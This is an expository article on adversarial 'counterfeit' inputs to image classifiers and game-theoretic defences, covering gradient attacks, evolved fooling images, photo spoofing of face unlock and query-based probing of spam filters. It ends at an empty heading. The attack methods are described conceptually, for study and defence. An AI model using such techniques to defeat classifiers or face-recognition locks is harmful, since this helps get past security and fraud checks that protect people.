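# Counterfeit inputs to image classifiers when the attacker knows everything: attacks and game-theoretic defences

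## Valid images, counterfeits and the game between attacker and defender

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the digit someone wrote, the animal in the frame or the name of the person at the camera. A counterfeit input is an image that the classifier accepts as a member of a class to which the image does not belong. Most research on such images uses the broader term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines as inputs that an attacker has built to make a classifier make a mistake.

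The attacker submits images, and the defender chooses the classifier that will label them. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so the contest is a game in the mathematical sense. In the full-information version, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and what each side stands to gain and lose. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed this version for spam filters in 2004, and researchers later applied it to image networks.

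### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and the last layer gives one score for each class, so ten for digits. The weights in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the correct class tends to get the highest score on a large set of labelled images.

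A final step, the softmax, turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into positive shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier returns the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same shares, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. Confidence therefore measures how a class scores relative to the others, not how much the image looks like that class.

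The shares add up to one for every input, and a plain digit classifier has no output that means "none of these", so it always has to choose a digit. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts this with ordinary software. A square-root function stops with an error when given a negative number, but a network trained on animals accepts any array of the right dimensions and labels a photograph of a car as an animal. The defender can add an option to refuse, as *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) does in a contest whose entries may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain".

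A label can win by a wide margin on an image that resembles nothing in the training set, which is less surprising given how few of the possible images are used in training. MNIST has 60,000 training images, while the number of possible grids is 256 to the power 784, or about 10 to the power 1,888. Training settles the labels near the examples, and the same arithmetic then assigns labels to everything else. The leading hypothesis in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is that a classifier of this type learns only p(y|X), the probability of a label given an image, and does so by dividing the whole space of images into regions. The region for "lion" can reach far beyond any picture of a lion, and a point deep inside it, far from every boundary, can get a very high confidence. A model that also learned p(X), the probability of the image itself, could discount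 such a point as an unlikely picture. In 2014 no model of that kind could handle large photographs, so the paper could not test the idea.

Someone who holds the parameters can compute more than the label. Every step from pixels to shares is known arithmetic, so the chain rule of calculus gives, for each pixel, the rate at which a class's share rises or falls as that pixel brightens. The full list of rates is the gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the network's error on an image X with class y as J(X, y) = −log p(y|X), hold the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to X. Training does the reverse: it holds the images fixed and moves the parameters. For the softmax the result has a simple form:

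∇ log pₖ = ∇zₖ − (p₁∇z₁ + … + p_K∇z_K)

Changing the pixels raises the share of class k if the score of class k rises faster than the weighted average of all the scores.

A small calculation shows why the gradient is so useful to an attacker. Suppose that, near some picture of a 7, brightening any one pixel by one grey level changes the score for "1" minus the score for "7" by 0.002, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Moving one pixel by five levels shifts the difference by only 0.01. Moving all 784 pixels by five levels, each in its favourable direction, shifts it by 7.84, which multiplies the odds of "1" against "7" by about 2,500. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the difference by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out. (The calculation ignores that a black pixel cannot get darker, and it treats the rates as constant, which is only roughly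 true over short distances.) An attacker with full information has the gradient, which gives the favourable direction for each pixel; without the parameters, the attacker would have to guess these directions or learn them by trial.

### Stating the standard

Defining a counterfeit requires a standard, a rule that decides what really belongs to each class. The attacker submits each image under a particular class. The image is valid if it meets the standard for that class, and counterfeit if it fails the standard but the classifier accepts it as a member of the class. The standard must not depend on the classifier, or the classifier would be right by definition.

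Under this definition, a failed attempt is not a counterfeit. Goodfellow deliberately defines "adversarial example" more broadly to include failed attempts, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. He also insists that the standard is correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. But he grants that for pictures of objects, human labels may be the best available approximation of correct behaviour.

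Researchers who rely on human labels do not all ask people the same question. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it some label from the classifier's domain. By this definition, a 7 altered so much that everyone reads it as a 1 is still valid, and so is a digitally altered dog that looks wildly unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal. They ran five programs that generate test images on three classification tasks. Automated checks passed 84% of the results as valid and matched the human assessors' judgements 78% of the time, but the images did not always keep their original label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore separately counts the images that people recognise as belonging to the domain and those that also keep their label, which is the criterion that matters for counterfeits.

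Brown and colleagues are stricter, admitting an image to their bird-or-bicycle contest only if every human judge calls it an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an altered image to look as unaltered as a genuine one, besides keeping its label. In its experiments, 346 people rated photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the standard allowed a gap of 0.2 between the ratings of genuine and altered images. All six attacks failed this test. The simplest, which shifts an image's hue and saturation, averaged −1.06, compared with 0.92 for the genuine photographs in the same experiment. Many of those images would still work as counterfeits if the attacker had to fool only the classifier and no person checked whether they looked altered.

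### Four test cases

An attacker adds faint noise to a real handwritten 7, and the classifier labels the result "1". People still see a 7, so the image is a counterfeit 1. It is also a counterfeit when judged by its origin, because the writer wrote a 7. If the attacker submitted the same file as a 7, it would be a valid input that the classifier gets wrong. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes of object. One step along the sign of the gradient halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest strengths they tried, starting at 2 grey levels out of 255. The classifier still mislabelled many of the altered images after the researchers printed and photographed them. At a strength of 128 levels, the same method also makes the picture unrecognisable to people, so the result no longer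 belongs in the same category as the altered 7, which people can still read.

The pattern that looks like noise and comes back as "0" with near certainty is a counterfeit by any of these standards, because it does not look like a digit and nobody wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues produced such images for all ten digits against a network that misread only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. They used a form of artificial evolution that keeps whichever random changes raise the network's confidence, and it reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. The method was less successful on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the noise-like images had reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes, although images made of regular, repeated shapes did far better, with a median confidence of 88%. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified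 Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) reports similar images for four small-image collections, including MNIST, and defines a "counterfeit" as an image far from the training data that still gets a near-perfect score. This definition includes the noise pattern but not the altered 7, which lies very close to a training image. The bird-or-bicycle contest allows images like the altered 7 but excludes meaningless patterns, because an attack counts there only if all the judges see a plain bird or a plain bicycle.

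Suppose a program generates an image that both people and the classifier read as a 3. If validity depends on appearance, the image is valid, the classifier is right and there is nothing to defend against. Software testers take this view and welcome generated digits as extra test material. The image is a counterfeit only if validity depends on origin, for instance if the system is supposed to accept only handwritten digits. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because the central bank did not issue it.

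Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, use that very comparison for a pair of networks that they train against each other. One, the counterfeiter, generates images; the other, the police, estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. They prove that, for a fixed generator and equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible detector outputs

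D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) say how often the image x turns up among real and among generated images. If x is three times as common among the real ones, D(x) is 0.75. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, D(x) is ½ for every image, and the detector does no better than a coin. This is a theorem about idealised functions. Actual generators match the real distribution only approximately, and a detector can exploit whatever difference remains. But there is a simpler argument that needs no theorem. If a scanned 3 and a generated 3 agree in every pixel, any program that looks only at pixels must treat them alike, and under a standard of origin it is wrong about one of them. The defender then needs evidence from outside the image, such as a record of where the file came from.

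If someone holds a printed photograph of a phone's owner up to the phone, the image that reaches the face recogniser does show the owner. A person asked who is in it would give the same name as the classifier. The image is still a counterfeit, because the lock should open only when the owner is present. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such fakes, places the attack at the capture device, before any classifier processes the image.

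This weakness is common. Which?, the British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them with a printed photo. The share that failed was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives a separate count of 92 failures among 133 phones that the Consumers' Association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale. Holding up a photo takes no knowledge of the phone's network, so these figures don't measure what a full-information attacker could do. They show what happens when the defender needs the person to be present but the camera records only appearance. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* reports Which?'s explanation that some phone cameras take flat pictures, in which a living person can't always be distinguished from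 a sharp photograph. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, iPhones generally resist the trick because their face unlock also senses depth, which a flat picture doesn't measure. Software can sometimes detect the attack in a flat picture, since a print may leave traces such as glare or a paper edge. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, measure for the American standards institute NIST how well software alone does this.

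### What the attacker wants and may do

A standard determines which images count as counterfeits, but not which of them a given attacker would bother to make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that papers on defence seldom specify this, and they list the rules that a paper ought to state, including the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, as when a banned person wants a camera to miss a match. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular label. For example, an intruder who wants a face recogniser to let them into a building must pass for somebody with access. Everyday counterfeits are mostly targeted, since the forger wants them accepted as a particular thing.

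Another rule concerns the attacker's permitted actions, for which they distinguish five possibilities.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | A setting that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so little that nobody can tell | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
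| Non-suspicious input | Any image that would strike a person as genuine | Passing face-matching cameras in disguise while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Any image that carries a required content | Spam in the form of a picture |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The altered 7 satisfies even the strictest of these rules. The generated 3 would pass as a non-suspicious input. The noise pattern and the printed photograph are allowed only under the loosest rule, which assumes that no guard is watching. Much depends on whether the attacker must start from a given image. A pirate has to stream tonight's match, but a spammer designs the picture from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure its distance.

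Gilmer and colleagues count well over fifty papers on defence that adopt the same rules: the attacker receives a random image from the data and may alter it within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under some stated distance. They object that they could find no security problem that matches these rules. In the usual example, someone subtly alters a stop sign to mislead a self-driving car, but it would be easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The budget also doesn't measure what people notice. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change under the usual distances.

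They also attacked what was then the strongest MNIST defence under the usual rules, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They ignored that limit but altered only the background, away from the strokes. Every digit stayed legible, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the digit also worked, with a median of six attempts before an error, and required no knowledge of the network. An attacker who is free to choose the image may not need to alter it, and can instead submit ordinary test images until one is misclassified. Several of the defences they reviewed had made this attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered images.

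Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissents in part. In a separate passage of the same paper, he replies that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them at will. In a lecture that year, he gives the budget a more modest purpose. Nobody can pay people to label every image an attacker might invent, so researchers assume that an image close enough to a labelled 7 is still a 7, and test on such images. Goodfellow calls this a toy game for basic research, and says the budget should be as large as possible without letting the true class change, whether or not people can see the alteration.

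Even in that role, the distance measure needs to be chosen carefully. Excluding the digit 1, he finds a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 2.83 apart in straight-line distance, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from the original and still a 4. Measuring the largest change to any one pixel puts the two cases in the right order, with 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the pair. Both arguments seem sound, and they are compatible. A perturbation budget is an easy-to-compute substitute for judging images by appearance, and it is valid only close to labelled images. A defence that holds within the budget handles the altered 7, but nobody has shown that it handles any of the other three cases.

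The remaining rule is who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect the counterfeits it produces and train on them, and usually wins. If the defender moves first, the classifier must withstand attacks designed specifically against it. Assuming that the attacker knows the classifier's parameters implies that the attacker moves second.

### Two classifiers, two counterfeits

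A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much the order of moves matters. The defender has two classifiers, A and B. The attacker has two counterfeits: *a* fools only A, and *b* fools only B. The attacker gains 1 if a counterfeit gets through and 0 otherwise.

| | Attacker submits *a* | Attacker submits *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 1 | 0 |
| Defender uses B | 0 | 1 |

The entries are the attacker's payoffs. A payoff is what a player gains from an outcome minus what they lose. Here the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. Many real contests are not zero-sum. For example, if *b* opened an account worth only half as much to the attacker, but cleaning up still cost the defender the full amount, the gains and losses would no longer cancel.

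A best response is the move with the highest payoff against a given move of the other side. The attacker's best response to A is *a*, the defender's best response to *a* is B, the attacker's to B is *b*, and the defender's to *b* is A again, so the best responses cycle and never settle. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and no single cell of the table is one.

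Suppose next that the defender permanently installs one classifier and the attacker can see which. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The attacker chooses the best response and wins whichever classifier the defender has installed. If the attacker commits first and the defender responds, the attacker never wins.

The defender can do better by choosing between A and B at random for each image. If the defender chooses A with probability p, submitting *a* succeeds with probability p and submitting *b* with probability 1 − p, so the attacker submits whichever is more likely to succeed. At p = 0.7, the attacker submits *a* and succeeds 70% of the time. The defender's best choice is p = ½, where each counterfeit succeeds half the time and the attacker gains nothing by preferring one. If the attacker also chooses *a* or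 *b* with equal probability, the defender cannot improve by favouring A or B. These equal odds therefore form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose the probabilities of their moves and then pick each move at random.

The defender only has to keep the result of the toss secret. An attacker who knows every parameter of A and B, and knows that the coin is fair, still succeeds with probability one half on each attempt (game theorists call this complete but imperfect information). With three attempts, each against a fresh toss, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 7/8. If the defender tosses only once and then keeps the same classifier, an attacker who fails with *a* knows that *b* will work.

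*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly larger example that contains the same structure, with points on a line instead of images. Half the data has the label −1 and sits at 0. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Each of the paper's two classifiers, used alone, misclassifies every point after the attacker has moved it. Choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers the error rate to three quarters. This helps only with the points at 0, where fooling each classifier takes a shift in a different direction and the attacker has to guess which classifier will be used. The points at −1 and 1 are still always misclassified, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers.

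*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks (2020)* proves that, in one formal version of the game, no equilibrium exists in which each side sticks to a single move. Meunier and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria always exist once both sides may randomise. How much a defender gains from one depends on how often real counterfeits, like *a* and *b*, each fool only one of the classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues trained two digit networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and images evolved against one drew the same label from the other in just 46% of cases. Between two ImageNet networks of different design, the figure was about 20%. Those images were evolved to fool only one network. When the experimenters ran the search against the average confidence of three ImageNet networks, it still found images that scored 90% or more for 231 of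 the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires each network to give the class at least 70%, so every one of those images fooled all three, and choosing among the networks at random would not have stopped it.

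## What the attacker is assumed to know

"Full information" covers three kinds of knowledge that an attacker can have separately. The attacker may know both sides' payoffs, which game theorists call complete information. The attacker may see the defender's move before replying, which they call perfect information. The attacker may also know the classifier's parameters, which security researchers call white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the classifier's outputs.

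When the defender tosses a coin to choose between classifiers A and B, the attacker knows everything except the result. Someone who downloads a published network has its parameters, but may not know how bad a false alarm is for the people who run it. If a company announces that it has hardened its face recogniser but keeps the network secret, attackers know the company's move but none of the network's parameters.

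In a zero-sum game, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so an attacker who knows its own payoffs needs little more to have complete information. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the attacker must learn the defender's payoffs separately to predict which classifier the defender will choose.

The main game models, all tested on spam, combine these kinds of knowledge differently. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the attacker all three. The defender commits to a set of parameters, and the attacker sees them and then changes the messages to minimise its cost function. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) also assumes complete information, but both players move at once. The attacker does not see the parameters, but can calculate them if the game has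 exactly one Nash equilibrium, because the cost functions determine it. The calculation is wrong if the defender has chosen other parameters. If there are two equilibria and each player prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both, so much of the paper is about when there is only one. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives the attacker the parameters of a classifier that the defender then replaces.

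| Game | Attacker knows both payoffs | Attacker sees the defender's move | Attacker knows the parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Yes | Only the original classifier | No |
| Brückner and Scheffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brückner and colleagues | Yes | No | Only by calculation |
| Coin toss between A and B | Yes | The odds, but not the result | Yes, for both candidates |

### An attacker one step behind

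Dalvi and colleagues start from naive Bayes, which was then the standard spam filter. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, turns these frequencies into points for or against each word, and blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold. They first assume complete information in a broad sense. Both players know everything each stands to gain or lose, and both know the trained filter, including which words it checks and the probabilities it has learned for them. The attacker can therefore compute which changes get a given spam message under the threshold with the least loss.

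They also assume that the attacker believes the defender suspects nothing, and so treats the plain filter as the one that will judge the message. The defender, however, expects the cheapest disguise, works out what each spam message would turn into, and deploys a second filter that looks for the results. In this filter, the probability that a spam message looks like x′ becomes

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

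where the sum runs over every message x that the attacker would send as x′, including x′ itself if it needs no disguise.

Suppose a message x′ makes up 0.1% of legitimate mail and 0.01% of undisguised spam. If half of all mail is spam, x′ is ten times as likely to be legitimate as spam, and the plain filter lets it through. But if x′ is also the easiest disguise for another 2% of spam, its share of spam rises to 2.01%, and it is about twenty times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

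Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before any attack, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each, the plain filter missed all 481, while the second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

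This recovery depends on the attacker's mistaken belief that the original filter is still in use. The attacker knows everything about that filter and nothing about its replacement. The second filter treats x′ as more likely to be spam only if x′ is the smallest change that disguises some spam message. The formula therefore suggests that a better-informed attacker could add enough surplus words to produce a message that is not the smallest disguise for any spam message. P_A would then equal the ordinary P, and the message would get through as it would have under the plain filter.

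Dalvi and colleagues leave the attacker's best response to the second filter for future work. They do run the game for many rounds, with an attacker who learns from the deployed filter's decisions but still models it as naive Bayes. When the attacker could only add words, the defender's payoff kept alternating between two values. Words that got spam through in one round looked suspicious in the next, so the attacker dropped them, which made them useful again.

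In the 2004 model, the defender therefore moves last, even though the model assumes complete information. An attacker who can inspect the classifier in use is a harder opponent, and the 93 missed messages don't show how well the second filter would do against one.

### The case for assuming the worst

The custom of assuming that the attacker knows everything comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace this history in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but object to making secrecy the main protection because it gives a false sense of security. *Adversarial Alignment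 for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a leak puts the robustness of the whole system at risk. For an image classifier, the secret is a file of parameters, and an attacker needs only one copy of it. Training a replacement may not help much, because images made to fool one network often fool others.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A classifier that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but one that withstands less informed attackers may not withstand a fully informed one.

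This argument requires the tester to try a strong attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines a classifier's "obscurity" to a particular attack as the error rate under the worst possible alterations minus the error rate that the attack achieves. If the worst alterations would fool a classifier on 90% of images and the attack finds them for only 20%, the obscurity is 70 percentage points, and the reported robust accuracy of 80% mostly reflects a poor search. This can happen even when the attacker has every parameter, because some defences make the gradient useless for finding images that fool the network without removing those images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks on seven published defences. It advises even defenders who keep the parameters secret to assume that the attacker knows the network's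 design and training method and can submit queries.

Kerckhoffs's rule still allows the defender some secrets. In cryptography, the method is public and the key is private, and a user can replace a key that leaks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies this to images. The defender transforms each image with a secret key before the network sees it, and everything else is public. The paper still considers this a white-box setting because the defender can replace the key and an attacker cannot extract it from the network or the training data. The analogy is imperfect because replacing the key means retraining the network. A random choice made separately for each image is a much easier secret to renew. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also accepts such secrets, as long as the attacker knows the distribution the defender draws from.

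### Objections from practice

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge in Dalvi and colleagues' model "unrealistic" and "rarely true in practice". Real attackers have to gather their knowledge from experience, observation and experiment. Lowd and Meek therefore worked out how much attackers can achieve through experiment alone.

One kind of attacker has a message that the filter blocks and another that it lets through, and can submit test messages. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one a word at a time until the verdict flips, which proves that the last word changed affects the filter. If the filter adds up points over continuous features, the attacker can then vary each feature until the verdict flips and so recover the weights almost exactly. If the filter checks only whether words are present, even deciding whether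 a particular word can ever matter is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

But the attacker does not need to know the weights. They can start from the accepted message and bring it closer to the ideal spam message by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, checking each time that the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek prove that when all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as many changes from the ideal one as are needed to pass the filter.

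They tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a word that affected the verdict. In the remaining runs, the attacker came within 17% of the minimum cost more than half the time and was never more than 50% above it. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. An attacker who starts without the parameters can therefore do nearly as well as one who has them, provided that the defender keeps answering. The attacker would learn much less from a door that locks after a few failed attempts than from an email account that anyone can write to.

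Brückner and colleagues describe full information about the classifier as "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies do not publish complete descriptions of their security measures. They also object to zero-sum models, in which the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of what the email provider wants. A model can include one of these pessimistic assumptions without the other. In the 2011 Stackelberg model, for example, the attacker knows the classifier but acts for profit.

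*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) challenges Kerckhoffs's principle. If the rules of the game let attackers probe a system freely while the defender learns nothing about them, those rules account for part of the attackers' advantage.

However, assuming that the attacker knows too little is also risky. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the Nash equilibrium protects the defender only if the attacker has no information about the classifier before acting. That guarantee no longer holds if a spammer can test messages against the filter. The choice of attacker model should therefore depend on whether attackers can access the classifier. They have full knowledge of a network whose parameters are published, but the objections to assuming full knowledge are much stronger when the network is behind a login with a strict limit on attempts.

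### When the defender does not know the attacker

Complete information also requires the defender to know what each attack is worth to the attacker, which is a strong assumption. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) replaces it with a Bayesian game, in which a player who does not know the opponent's payoffs assigns a probability to each possible "type" of opponent. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if input v gets through and loses Lᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. In the basic model, the defender knows how common each type is and how valid inputs are distributed, but not which type sent a given input. The attacker knows all of this as well as their own type.

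The defender's strategy comes down to a probability π(v) of flagging each input. By submitting v, an attacker of type i can expect to gain

Uᵢ(v) − π(v) · (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v))

To hold this gain to some cap Gᵢ, the defender has to flag v with a probability of at least

(Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v))

With several types, the defender computes this for each and uses the largest value, or zero if all are negative. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that a defence of this form is always optimal. However many different inputs there are, the defender then only has to choose one cap per type, balancing the attackers' gains against the losses from false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau also show that the defender can set the caps using labelled examples, without prior knowledge of how common the types are or what valid inputs look like.

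The illustration uses 284,807 European card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. There is one type of attacker, who gains the payment amount A if undetected and loses nothing if caught. The formula simplifies to 1 − G/A, so the defender never flags payments below G and flags larger ones with a probability that rises with the amount. If a false alarm costs the bank 0.6% of the payment, the best defence flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9, which implies a cap G of roughly €70. If a false alarm costs 7.4%, the probability falls to about 0.1 and the cap rises to roughly €630.

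This defence minimises the damage under the attacker's best response, so it stays optimal even if attackers learn the flagging probabilities. Roussillon and Loiseau did not test it on images. Applying it to images would require putting a value on each image for each type of attacker, which is much harder than reading the amount off a payment.

### When the attacker knows only the family

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes an attacker who knows less, and reports results on images. The attacker cannot see or query the target network, but knows a family F of classifiers that includes it and has images similar to the target's training data. F can contain only the target, which amounts to white-box access, or every network of a certain general design.

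The attacker trains two networks against each other. A generator g alters images within the perturbation budget, and a stand-in classifier f from the family learns to label the altered images correctly:

max over g, min over f in F, of the average error of f on the altered images

The error is a smooth measure of how wrong the classifier's output is, not a count of mistakes. As the classifier f improves, g has to produce alterations that work even against the best classifier in the family, which should then also work against the unseen target. In the simplest case, with two classes and a linear classifier, the best attack moves every image of a class by the same amount in the same direction, towards the other class.

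Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium if the family is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two of its members is also a member. Neural networks of a fixed design do not form a convex family, so the evidence for them is experimental. When the attacker knew the network's design but not its training images, the altered images fooled ordinary networks 89.5% of the time on MNIST and 87.0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack was much less effective against a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool its current version. That network's error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

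Many cases lie between knowing a family and knowing every parameter, and not all of them can be ranked. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort what an attacker may know about an image classifier into four categories: the model, the data, the training and the defence. Within each category, one piece of knowledge ranks above another if the attacker could work out the second from the first. Parameters rank above scores, and scores above labels, because someone with the parameters can compute the scores for any image, and someone with the scores can read off the label. The exact design of the network ranks above a list of possible designs. But an attacker can't work out the scores from the design or the design from the scores, so neither ranks above the other. This partial ordering is more precise than the usual terms such as "black-box", because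 two black-box attackers may differ in whether they have the training images, in which case their success rates are not directly comparable.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum then compared published results on undefended ImageNet networks:

| What the attacker had | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 96–100% |
| Labels returned for submitted images | 99% |
| Training data, training method and a list of possible designs | 72–93% |

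These figures come from papers that used different perturbation budgets and distance measures, so small gaps between them mean little. They do suggest that even the weakest of these attackers succeeds most of the time against undefended networks. Of the 83 papers on attacks since 2022 that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected, none gave the attacker any information about the defence.

### What disclosure costs the defender

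In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the classifier is defended. They ran nine attacks on 181 image networks, some ordinary and others hardened with published defences. The attacker has no contact with the target before the attack, so they alter an image to fool a substitute network and submit it to the target, hoping it fools the target too. Each pixel changes by at most 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

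On average, images made with an undefended substitute did more damage to undefended targets, and images made with a defended substitute did more damage to defended ones. The attacker therefore wants to match the defender's choice. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs, given as the percentage of images misclassified, were:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
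| Substitute undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Substitute defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The best responses cycle, as they do in the game with classifiers A and B. If neither player sees the other's choice, in equilibrium the defender uses an undefended network 21.53% of the time and the attacker's payoff is 36.07%. If the defender has to reveal its choice first, its best option is the defended network. The attacker then uses a defended substitute and gets 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points more than without disclosure. On CIFAR-10, the defended network is better for the defender whichever substitute the attacker uses. The attacker can predict this without being told, so the payoff is 29.47% with or without disclosure.

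These payoffs include mistakes that the networks make even without an attack. The defended networks misclassify 12.28% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 28.34% on ImageNet. At equilibrium, the attack adds about 17 percentage points to the error rate on CIFAR-10 and about 9 on ImageNet.

Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases (nine attacks on each of the two datasets), by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. The largest gain came from an attack on CIFAR-10 that a sensible attacker would not choose, because others do more damage. When the attacker could choose any of the nine attacks, disclosure gave the attacker no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 test images.

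Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security and that hiding the defence helps the defender. The direction of the effect follows from the game, but the effect is too small to give a defender much reason for secrecy. How much transparency hurts the defender also depends on what is disclosed. In their model, a transparent defender has to commit to one kind of network and say which. In a zero-sum game like this one, a defender could instead announce the 21.53% and lose nothing, as long as each draw stayed secret, which is the kind of secret Kerckhoffs's rule allows.

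The attacker's choice of substitute mattered much more than disclosure. Earlier tests had used only undefended substitutes, and the best attack using one added 4.61 points of error to defended CIFAR-10 networks. The best attack using a defended substitute added 17.19 points. An attacker can switch to a defended substitute without any disclosure, by guessing that an important system has some protection.

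No attack in the study uses the target's own parameters, so the study measures the value of partial knowledge, not full information. For a rough comparison, a white-box attack in the earlier survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum added 27 to 32 points of error on three defended ImageNet networks. The best transferred attack in the later study added about 8 points on such networks. The networks differed, but the gap is far larger than anything the defender lost by disclosing that a defence existed.

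## What attacks and mistakes cost each side

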